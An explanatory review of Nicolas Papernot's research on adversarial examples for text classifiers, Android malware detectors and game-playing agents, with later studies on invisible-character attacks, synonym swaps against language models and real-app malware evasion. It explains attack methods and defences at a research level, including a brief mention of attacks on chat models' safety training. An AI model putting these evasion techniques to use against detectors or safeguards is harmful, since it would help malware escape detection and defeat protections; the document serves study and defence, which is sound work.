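# Nicolas Papernot on adversarial examples beyond images: text sequences, malware and reinforcement-learning policies

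## What is an adversarial example, and why might attacks on images not carry over?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after someone adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to the pixels. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and for the next few years researchers studied it in these networks mainly with images.

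Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student under Patrick McDaniel at Pennsylvania State University, tried the same methods on other material with several groups of co-authors. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (April 2016), with Papernot as first author and McDaniel among the co-authors, attacked networks that take in text word by word. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (preprint June 2016, revised September 2017), with Kathrin Grosse of Saarland University as first author, attacked detectors of malicious Android apps. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (February 2017), with Sandy Huang of the University of California, Berkeley, as first author, attacked agents that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error.

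### The smallest change that alters the answer

For an input x that a classifier f labels correctly, Papernot and colleagues define an adversarial example as x* = x + z, where z is the smallest change for which f(x + z) ≠ f(x). This change is usually called the perturbation.

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured, and such a measure is called a norm. The max norm records only the largest change to any single value. Another common measure counts how many values have changed. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 1/255 of the full range is a tiny change by the max norm but the largest possible by the count. Turning five black pixels white changes few values, but changes each by the maximum amount. Nobody can in general compute the true minimum for a deep network, so practical attacks use a change that is small enough for their purpose.

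Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, notes that the field has no agreed definition of an adversarial example. He prefers to define it broadly as an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, whether or not the change is small. This definition fits malware better, since the owner of a phone never looks at how much of an app's file has changed.

### Moving every value a little

To find a perturbation, an attacker usually starts by computing a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error grows as each input value increases. Engineers compute similar rates when they train a network, but for its internal weights, which they then adjust to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the error.

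Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. The sign function keeps the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every input value moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. The attacker needs to compute only one gradient.

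A linear model shows why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. The attacker raises each input by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. These changes all move the sum in the same direction, for a total shift of 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the model classifies inputs by whether the sum is above or below zero, a shift of this size is enough to change the classification of any input that scored within 1.0 of zero. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.1, they would typically shift the sum by about 0.03. With only ten inputs, the attacker could shift the sum by just 0.01. Images have thousands of pixels, which is a large part of why they are so easy to attack.

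Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change that large is easy to see, but the digits stay legible because nearly all their pixels are black or white. For the panda image, an ε of only 0.007 was enough, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

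### Changing a few values a lot

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead changed a few pixels drastically and left most of the picture alone. Their saliency-map attack also lets the attacker choose which wrong answer to aim for. It uses the Jacobian, which they call the forward derivative, a table of how fast each output of the network changes with each input value. The FGSM gradient measures only how the error changes, whereas the Jacobian covers each class separately.

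Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a handwritten 0 as a 7. She computes the Jacobian for the image and uses it to score every pixel. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the network's output for 7 or raise the combined output for the other nine digits. Otherwise, its score is the rate at which the output for 7 rises multiplied by the rate at which the combined output for the other digits falls. These scores form the saliency map. She brightens the pixel with the highest score and runs the network again. She repeats this, computing a new Jacobian each time, until the network classifies the image as a 7 or she reaches a preset limit on the number of changed pixels.

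In practice the team scored pixels in pairs, because very few pixels pass both tests alone by raising the target class and lowering the others. In their example, one pixel raises the target class at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at 0.1, so it narrowly fails. A second pixel, with rates of −0.5 and −6, also fails. Their combined rates are 4.5 and −5.9, which pass comfortably.

The attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts on digit images, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. It set those pixels to full brightness, which made the changes plainly visible, so the team asked 349 people online to read original and altered digits. When no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, participants named the digit correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered images. A change counts as small for this attack if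 a person still reads the right digit, which is a weaker standard than in the panda example.

### Attacks without access, and two defences

FGSM and the saliency-map attack are white-box attacks, which means the attacker needs the model's internal parameters to compute the derivatives. In a black-box attack, she does not have the parameters and can at best submit inputs and observe the outputs. She can still fool the model because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others trained on the same task, a property called transferability. She sends the target model a batch of inputs, trains a substitute model on the outputs, attacks the substitute with white-box methods, and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

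Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on two simpler models. When a simpler model and the deep network both erred, the nearly linear model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the much less linear model did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the hypothesis, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain every case.

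In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to give them the same labels as the original inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network as usual, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities ("95% dog") instead of hard labels ("dog"). Training on these softer targets should make the second network's output change less when the input changes slightly.

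In *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) wrote that researchers knew many attacks and very few defences, and hoped this would improve within a year. Two months later, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explained why the known defences disappoint. If a classifier reports only its top label, a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to push. But every input that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can train a smooth substitute model, attack that, and rely on the resulting examples transferring to the original. Goodfellow and Papernot call this kind of defence gradient masking. They found that adversarial training and distillation, a defence proposed in a paper with Papernot as first author, both mask gradients by accident, since examples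 made on another model often succeed where a direct attack fails. Models trained against one-step attacks such as FGSM were also usually fooled by slower attacks that take many steps.

Goodfellow and Papernot traced the imbalance between attack and defence to two causes. First, adversarial examples are solutions to an optimisation problem that nobody has good theoretical tools to describe, so it is hard for a defender to prove that none remain. Second, a secure model must respond well to every possible input, while an attacker needs only one that fails. They left open whether defence is hopeless in principle or whether defenders might one day hold the advantage, as they do in cryptography. In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that existing defences lacked verification, as distinct from testing. Papernot (2018) held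 to this view and named verification and "admission control" among the most promising research directions.

He is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto, where he heads the CleverHans Lab. He also co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. On the Steacie Prize's page *Nicolas Papernot* (2025), he describes the black-box work as the point when attacks on machine learning were "no longer a hypothetical threat".

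### What pictures make easy

Attacks on images rely on some properties that other data may not have. An attacker can raise or lower pixel values by almost any amount, and the numbers the network receives correspond directly to the picture, so finding a perturbation in the numbers also gives the attacker the altered picture. People can judge by eye whether the change matters, and it doesn't if they still see a panda. The classifier also gives only one label per picture, so the attack succeeds as soon as that label is wrong.

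Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier that looks up each word in a dictionary of 10,000 and converts it to a row of 128 numbers. The derivatives show which way to nudge those numbers, but the nudged row will almost never match any word. Readers can also see every substituted word, so the test of a change is whether the sentence still makes sense and means the same. The classifier gives one label per review, but a second network in the same study outputs a whole sequence, so the attacker has to push its output towards a chosen series of values.

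Android malware features can't be changed gradually as pixels can, and people can't judge by eye whether an altered app is close enough to the original. An app either requests a permission or it doesn't. Grosse and colleagues replace the requirement that the input look unchanged with a stricter one, that the altered app must still work. As with image classification, the model makes one prediction per input. Papernot and colleagues had remarked in 2015 that malware is harder to perturb than images, and thought that an attack that changes few features would help.

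Huang and colleagues fed their game-playing agents images of the screen, so the input is almost the same as in image classification, and an attacker can still make small pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice. The main difference is that the agent chooses one action after another and is judged by its score over the whole game. A single wrong move may have no effect, or it may lose the ball. The attacker also has no list of correct actions, so the team treated the action the agent rated highest as the correct one.

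### Attacks on PDF malware before 2016

Security researchers had been fooling classifiers outside vision for years before Szegedy's work on images. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, a talk by Goodfellow (2017), opens with a timeline that starts with a 2004 attack on spam filters and lists Battista Biggio's 2013 work ahead of Szegedy's.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted as a preprint four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often certain keywords occur in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break it, while adding one is easy, so they followed the gradient but allowed the counts only to increase. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on just 100 files did only slightly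 worse.

Small neural networks looked much safer at first, because their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files and the search stalled immediately. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards known harmless files, the attack worked on them too. This looks much like the gradient masking that Papernot and Goodfellow would describe in 2017.

Two members of that team, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked a live system in 2014. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, they inserted dummy content into 100 malicious PDFs and submitted them to PDFrate, a public online detector. Knowing only some of the features PDFrate used, they lowered its scores from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. They also tested the defence PDFrate's designers had proposed, training on examples of the expected attack. It worked against that exact attack, but detection accuracy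 fell below 10% against any other. In February 2016, two months before the paper on text, Xu, Qi and Evans's *Automatically Evading Classifiers* described an automatic search for variants that evade detection and keep their malicious behaviour.

So researchers already knew about hard limits on allowed changes and the need to keep a file working when Papernot and his co-authors took up these problems. However, the PDF detectors used counts and other summary properties of a file, and an attacker could pad the file with content that no reader would see. In a film review, by contrast, the reader sees every word, and word order matters.

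## Can changing a few words fool a recurrent neural network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time, such as a sentence word by word. It keeps a running summary of the input so far, called the hidden state, and combines it with each new word to produce the next state. The weights stay the same at every step, so the network can process sentences of any length.

In April 2016, Papernot and colleagues, including Ananthram Swami and Richard Harang of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested whether attacks developed on images would work on recurrent neural networks. They used film reviews as a stand-in for intelligence reports.

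### Unfolding the loop

The simplest network in the study computes its state h and output y at step t as follows:

h(t) = tanh(w · h(t−1) + w_in · x(t) + b)

y(t) = w_out · h(t) + c

Here x(t) is the input at step t, the w terms are weights, b and c are constants, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a diagram of this network, an arrow runs from the hidden state back to itself. An attacker computes gradients with the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along each path from input to output. The loop looks like an obstacle because a path that goes round it never ends. The 2015 paper on the saliency-map attack covered only networks without loops and left this problem for later work.

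The solution is to draw a separate copy of the network for each step. The first copy reads the first word and passes its state to the second copy, which reads the second word, and so on. A three-word sentence then passes through three copies in a row, with no loop, and the chain rule works as usual. If the network has a single hidden neuron, the first input affects the third output at this rate:

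∂y(3)/∂x(1) = w_out · (1 − h(3)²) · w · (1 − h(2)²) · w · (1 − h(1)²) · w_in

Each 1 − h² factor is the slope of tanh at one step, and each w carries the influence one step forward. Repeating this calculation for every pair of input and output steps gives an ordinary Jacobian.

Engineers had been unfolding recurrent networks to train them since the late 1980s, so the attack needed no new mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM on a network with recurrent connections.

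### Steering an output sequence

When a network outputs a series of numbers, merely changing the output is too weak a goal, since almost any change to the input will shift the numbers a little. Papernot and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose a target series y* and look for the smallest change z that satisfies

‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ

where Δ is the error she is willing to accept. She might measure the size of z by the number of input steps she has to alter.

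The team tried this on a small network trained on 100 artificial pairs of input and output sequences, each ten steps long. They built the pairs so that the output depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change one output step, the attacker picks input values with a large Jacobian entry for that step and small entries for the others. In the one example in the paper, large changes to one input value at step 4 and another at step 6 altered the output at steps 5 and 8, which fits the built-in delays.

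The team gave no success rate and left a quantitative test to future work. Their rule for choosing which way to move the input is also flawed because it uses the sign of the target value instead of the sign of the target minus the current output. If the output is 0.9 and the target is 0.5, the rule pushes the output up, away from the target.

### Choosing a replacement word

An attacker can freely adjust the numbers in the artificial sequences, but in a film review she has to replace one whole word with another. Papernot and colleagues use the Jacobian to choose a replacement that lies in roughly the right direction. The classifier has only two classes, positive and negative, so lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, and the attacker doesn't need a saliency map.

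Suppose word vectors have three numbers instead of 128, and the classifier rates a review as negative. The attacker wants to replace the word "dull", whose vector is (0.2, −0.5, 0.4). The output for "negative" changes at rates of 3, −1 and 2 with respect to these numbers, in order. To lower that output, she looks for a word with a smaller first number, a larger second and a smaller third. Her candidates are "awful", with the vector (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and "superb", with (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1).

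She subtracts each candidate's vector from that of "dull" and compares the signs with those of the gradient, which are +, −, +. For "superb" the difference is (0.5, −0.6, 0.3), and all three signs match. For "awful" it is (−0.4, 0.2, 0.3), and only the last sign matches, so she chooses "superb". Multiplying each rate by the change in the corresponding number gives an estimated effect on the "negative" output of −2.7 for "superb" and +0.8 for "awful", so her choice is correct.

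The paper's prose can be read as subtracting the current word from the candidate, which would select words that strengthen the current label. The algorithm printed beside it correctly subtracts the candidate from the current word.

The method is crude in two ways. It ignores the size of each difference, so a negligible change counts as much as a large one. The gradient also describes the effect of only tiny changes, while the new word's vector may be far from the old one. If a replacement doesn't flip the label, the attacker replaces another word. The algorithm doesn't specify which word to try next or limit how many she may replace.

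### Nine words in seventy-one

The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a memory cell that helps it keep or discard information over long passages. The team trained it on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on 500 others. It classified 100% of the training reviews correctly, but only 78.21% of the test reviews.

They then attacked 2,000 training reviews and flipped the label of every one, replacing on average 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about one in eight. Some reviews needed far fewer replacements. One read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to make the classifier get it wrong. The altered sentence is ungrammatical, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film.

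The 100% success rate means little by itself, since the attack stops only when the label flips. The number of replacements is more informative but also hard to interpret. The team attacked only reviews from the network's training set, and the gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that it had partly memorised them. Unseen reviews might need more or fewer replacements. The team also didn't report how many randomly chosen words it would take to flip a review, so the result doesn't show how much the Jacobian helped.

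It is also unclear how many of the flipped labels were mistakes. Nine strongly positive words in a 71-word review could change a person's reading of it too, which would make the new label right. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) discuss a similar case from a later attack, which added "cram cheesy" to a sentence praising an actor's best screen work and switched the classifier's label from positive to negative. They point out that the sentence's meaning may have changed as well.

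Papernot and colleagues called their experiments a preliminary validation and wrote that future work should address grammar and make the altered text indistinguishable to humans. Their attack was white-box, and they expected a black-box version for recurrent networks to require further research.

### Keeping the meaning

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changes letters instead of words, which largely avoids the problem of altering the text's meaning. The attack uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the model's error. Unlike the 2016 method, it uses the size of each gradient value as well as its sign. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto made a news classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. The attack fooled this classifier on more than 90% of articles. The changes had little effect on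 human readers, whose accuracy at naming the topic fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The classifier was different and the limit on replacements much tighter, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 100% reported in 2016. But it suggests that much of the success of word attacks comes from being free to change a sentence's meaning.

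Later attacks replaced words with synonyms, again with high reported success rates. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested two of the best by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the altered text kept its meaning. They set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. One attack had changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". When they tightened TextFooler's rules to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

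Some of the surviving examples are convincing. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". Morris and colleagues classify the 2016 attack as a synonym attack, but its algorithm never checks for synonyms and replaced "I" with "Excellent" in one example.

### Changes that a reader can't see

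Papernot returned to text five years later as a co-author of *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which showed how to attack a model without visibly changing the text. Computers store text as a series of character codes, and different series can look the same on screen. An attacker can insert invisible characters, replace a Latin "A" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, store letters in the wrong order with codes that make the screen display them correctly, or add a letter followed by a backspace. Because the model receives different codes, it may treat a familiar word as unknown.

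This attack needs no gradient, so it works on black-box models. It starts with 32 random sets of insertions, queries the model with each, mixes them to produce new sets, and keeps those that do more damage. Boucher and colleagues used it successfully on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Examples made for one company's translation service also degraded the other's.

They also tested a classifier that sorts short texts into six emotions, trying to make it assign each of the six labels to each text. With at most five insertions, the most effective technique succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. About a sixth of attempts would have succeeded without any change, since one of the six labels was the model's original output. Invisible characters had no effect on this classifier, probably because its software discards them before the text reaches the model.

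Defending against this attack is easier than defending against word swaps. Boucher and colleagues converted each altered sentence to an image and read it back with optical character recognition before translating it. This stopped every attack except some that used look-alike letters, but it lowered translation quality by 6.2% on unaltered text. Removing invisible characters is simpler, but it leaves look-alike letters in place.

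Some recent language models can cope with much of this kind of noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every letter of school maths problems, hoping to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. With one per letter, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese reasoning model, fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. With three, it still solved 70.6%. The smaller Qwen3-30B dropped from 95.6% to 57.5% with one per letter and to 2.2% with three. Zhuo and colleagues chose the characters at random, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging ones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models often recognise look-alike letters and restore the originals, but fail on some that people read easily.

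### Altered words and today's language models

The comparison with random replacements, missing in 2016, now exists for small language models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 5% of the words or word fragments in passages given to six such models. They chose the replacements either with a HotFlip-style gradient search or at random, in the same positions. They measured how far each model's continuation differed from its continuation of the unaltered passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random replacements gave a difference of 0.18 in every model and gradient-chosen ones gave between 0.24 and 0.26, so random changes alone produced much of the effect.

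Synonym attacks still work on some larger models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes one that cut the accuracy of Meta's small Llama 3 8B model on film-review sentences from 90.12% to 57.86%. Two rival attacks got it no lower than 84.48%. The attack took its replacements from a dictionary of vetted synonyms, but some of the altered sentences may still have changed meaning, since the attacks that Morris and colleagues criticised chose synonyms in a similar way. Attackers can also have a language model do the rewriting. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that texts rewritten this way misled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four classification tasks, and often fooled other models too.

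Stronger models make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos and extra spaces, split or merged words, and deleted minor words in six sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the samples they checked, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The most harmful of these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.49 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5, both 2025 models since replaced by newer ones. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile than it is, but on a narrower set of changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Romanou and colleagues applied the same kinds of change to every question and did not search for the wording most likely to mislead the model, so a determined attacker could probably do more harm.

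These figures don't give a single measure of robustness. *perturber* (2026) points out that each study programs its own versions of the changes, and small differences between them make the results hard to compare. Researchers have also used related searches to attack the safety training of chat models, which *RL-ATTACK* (2026) notes can give unsafe answers to adversarial prompts.

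## Can malware be altered to evade a neural-network detector and still work?

An Android app is a package that contains code and a manifest, a file listing the app's components and the permissions it needs. Grosse and colleagues tested whether the saliency-map attack could get malicious apps past a neural network that classifies such packages. They knew of no public detector of this kind, so they trained their own. The attack got most malware past it, but only in simulation. The team altered the detector's input data and argued that the corresponding apps would still work. Later researchers tested how far such changes carry over to real apps.

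### How an app becomes a list of features

The training data came from DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Daniel Arp and colleagues introduced it in 2014, along with a detector of the same name. A program scans each app without running it and records which of 545,333 features it contains. A feature might be permission to send text messages or a call to a function that reads the phone's ID. Each app becomes a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature. The average app has only 48 of the features, so nearly all the entries are zeros. More than half the features are network addresses, few of which occur in more than one app.

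Demontis, Melis and colleagues note in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) that such a scan is light enough to run on a phone but misses any code the app downloads or decrypts after it starts.

The original DREBIN detector gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and flags the app if the total is zero or more. Grosse and colleagues' main networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Malware makes up only 4% of the collection, so the team trained three networks on batches containing 30%, 40% and 50% malware. These networks missed between 6.4% and 9.7% of malicious apps and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 4.0% of benign ones. Both error rates were a little worse than those of the original detector, which missed 6.1% of malicious apps and wrongly flagged 1% of benign ones.

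### Switching on one feature at a time

The attacker in this study may only add features, because removing them could break the malware. She may add at most 20, all in the app's manifest file, where each takes one extra line. The average malicious app has 62 features, and half of all malicious apps have between 35 and 83, so an average app with 20 additions is still within that range.

As with the film reviews, there are only two classes, benign and malicious, so the attacker can use the Jacobian without a saliency map. She computes how fast the benign output rises with each feature, ignores features that are already present or off limits, and switches on the one with the highest rate. She then recomputes the rates for the altered list and repeats the process until the network classifies the app as benign, she has used her 20 additions, or no remaining feature would help.

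Suppose the network gives a malicious app a 0.10 probability of being benign, and the app lacks four features, A to D. This probability changes at a rate of 0.20 for A, 0.15 for B, −0.05 for C and 0.40 for D. D would help most, but it belongs to the code, so the attacker adds A. The probability rises to 0.22. She recomputes the rates and finds 0.04 for B and 0.35 for C, because this network has learned to associate C with benign apps when A is also present. She adds C, the probability rises to 0.55, and the network classifies the app as benign.

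Adding A raised the probability by 0.12, less than the 0.20 estimated from its rate. As in the attack on film reviews, derivatives only roughly predict the effect of large changes, and a feature can only jump from 0 to 1. Recomputing the rates after every addition keeps the errors from accumulating.

### How often the attack worked

The team measured the misclassification rate, the share of correctly detected malware that passes as benign after alteration. The rate was 63%, 64% and 69% for the three main networks, with an average of 13 to 15 added features. The 2017 published version reports only these three networks. The 2016 preprint covers 35, with rates from 35% to 84%.

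The network with the 84% rate had two layers of ten neurons. The same design had a rate of only 56% when malware made up 40% of its training batches instead of 50%. A difference this large suggests that the rate depends heavily on chance in training, and the team reports only one result per configuration.

Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, replicated one of the main networks at Google. His version classified unaltered apps more accurately, yet the attack fooled it on 96.7% of the malware, compared with 63% in the original study. The exact percentage therefore means little, but the attack fooled both networks on most malware samples.

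The paper also contains two slips. It states that a higher share of malware in training generally makes a network harder to fool, but for the three main networks the misclassification rate rises from 63% to 69% as the share goes from 30% to 50%. It also states that the attack used 89 manifest features, or 0.0004% of those available, but 89 out of roughly 234,000 is about 0.04%.

Even with this correction, the attack relied on few features. About a quarter of the 89 features each appeared in more than 1,000 altered samples. The networks had apparently learned to treat a few manifest entries as strong evidence that an app is harmless, even though anyone can add them.

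### Defences

Grosse and colleagues first tried training the network on fewer features, hoping to give the attacker fewer to exploit. This mostly made evasion easier. With manifest features alone, the misclassification rate rose to as much as 99%. The team attributes this to each feature having more influence when there are fewer of them. In this case the attacker could also add any feature the network used.

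Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, cut the evasion rate to about 40%. It also lowered accuracy from 96–98% to 93–95%, and the distilled networks missed more malware. On images, Papernot and colleagues had reported rates of around 5% after distillation.

Kouzemtchenko showed that even the improvement was misleading. In his replication, distillation cut the success rate of a direct attack to as little as 3.4%, but 95.3% of the adversarial examples made on the undefended network still fooled a distilled one. Goodfellow and Papernot had warned of this effect, called gradient masking, in 2017.

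Grosse and colleagues tested adversarial training by training each network a little further on 20, 100 or 250 altered samples labelled as malicious. For the network trained with 30% malware, the misclassification rate fell from 73% to 67% with 100 samples but rose to 79% with 250. They suggest that with too many samples, the network adapts to one style of alteration. The 73% starting rate is odd, since the main results give 63% for a network with the same design and malware share. Compared with 63%, even 67% would be worse. The network trained with 50% malware improved only from 69% to 68%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that adversarial training gives a "consistent reduction".

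The team reran the same attack on each defended network and didn't try one designed to get around the defence. In the published version, they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about a defence may be able to evade it.

Kouzemtchenko's own defence cuts the attack's success rate to 0%. He allowed no negative weights in the network and gave it a single output, the malware score. Adding a feature therefore can't lower the value of any hidden neuron or the score, so it can't make an app look more harmless. The network missed 6.29% of malware, the same as his unrestricted network, but its false alarm rate was 0.75%, up from 0.21%.

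This guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who can hide a suspicious feature from the scan can still lower the score. A similar design for Windows malware also performed worse, raising many false alarms and lowering detection by an average of 13%.

Demontis and colleagues took a milder approach with Sec-SVM, a variant of the DREBIN detector that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Suppose an app scores 2.4 and any score below zero counts as benign. Adding one harmless-looking feature with a weight of −3 is enough to evade detection. If no weight can go below −0.25, the attacker has to add at least ten features. Sec-SVM makes evasion take more work but doesn't prevent it, and later studies often use it as a benchmark.

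### Why a list of numbers is not an app

Grosse and colleagues worked in what researchers now call feature space, the lists of numbers that a model reads, while the apps themselves belong to the problem space. For images the two are nearly the same, but no formula turns an altered list of ones and zeros back into an app. The team argued that every change in their attack corresponds to a manifest line that does no harm, but they did not report running an altered app.

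Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a real attack:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker must be able to make the changes, for example by adding code where she can't safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered app must still do what it did before.
- **Plausibility:** it must look like a genuine app to a person who inspects it.
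- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes must survive routine clean-up by other software, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. She may want to add only feature A, but the smallest working piece of code that contains A may also contain F and G. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features. If x is the original feature list, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. The attacker generally can't calculate η exactly in advance. If G is common in malware, the altered app may look more suspicious than the original. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack is possible only if a feature-space attack exists, though the existence of one doesn't guarantee that a real attack is possible.

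The 2016 attack largely avoids side effects because it adds only features that need a single manifest line. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that such lines leave the malware working, but object that a simple check could find and remove permissions the code never uses, or declarations of components that don't exist. They also consider the limit of 20 features unrealistic, since a real attacker can add more if the app still works and looks normal.

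They then built an attack that altered real apps using code from benign ones. Excluding apps on which their software crashed, the attack evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time, and it usually took less than two minutes per app. To check that the altered apps worked, they installed and started them on a simulated phone. Papernot was the paper's shepherd, the reviewer who oversees its final revisions.

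### Checking that altered malware still works

Installing and starting an altered app shows very little about whether it still behaves as before, because malicious code often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen. Scano, Soi and colleagues, including Battista Biggio, compared original and altered apps more closely in *DroidBreaker* (2026). They ran each pair on a real phone for four minutes and recorded errors and calls to system functions. An altered app passed only if it caused no errors and made all the calls the original had made.

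They applied this test to their own attack and three earlier ones, including ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023):

| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
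| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The code released by Pierazzi and colleagues produced four altered apps from 100 malware samples against DREBIN, and none against Sec-SVM. Changes in the software the code depends on may explain some of these failures, since Scano and colleagues had to try several combinations of tool versions. For the repaired attack, Scano and colleagues' paper gives 38 in the text but 32 in the table. With either figure, the basic checks made the earlier attacks look much more successful than they were.

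Side effects explain part of the difference. The repaired attack changed an average of 914 components per app, such as permissions and function calls, while DroidBreaker changed about nine. Scano and colleagues designed both DroidBreaker and the test, and four minutes may be too short to trigger everything a malicious app does. Still, DroidBreaker provides better evidence than the 2016 study did that malware can evade a detector and keep working.

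Scano and colleagues also tested commercial products by submitting original and altered malicious apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps, and 13%, or about nine scanners, still flagged the altered versions. Changing only the apps' digital signature lowered the detection rate from 27% to 22%, so about a third of the drop came from the new signature rather than the adversarial changes.

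Scano and colleagues also dispute the objection about clean-up, arguing that removing unused code automatically is difficult and error-prone, and that no machine-learning malware detector does it. This is a fair point about code, but checking a manifest for unused permissions should be easier. It is unknown how many of the 2016 study's altered samples would pass such a check.

### How researchers score detectors now

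A 2025 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, addressed several of these problems. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for the attack tests, a detector could wrongly flag at most 1% of benign apps, so no one could win by flagging nearly everything. The organisers then measured how much malware it still caught after an attacker had changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features. Separate tracks covered attacks on real apps and the loss of accuracy as apps change over the years.

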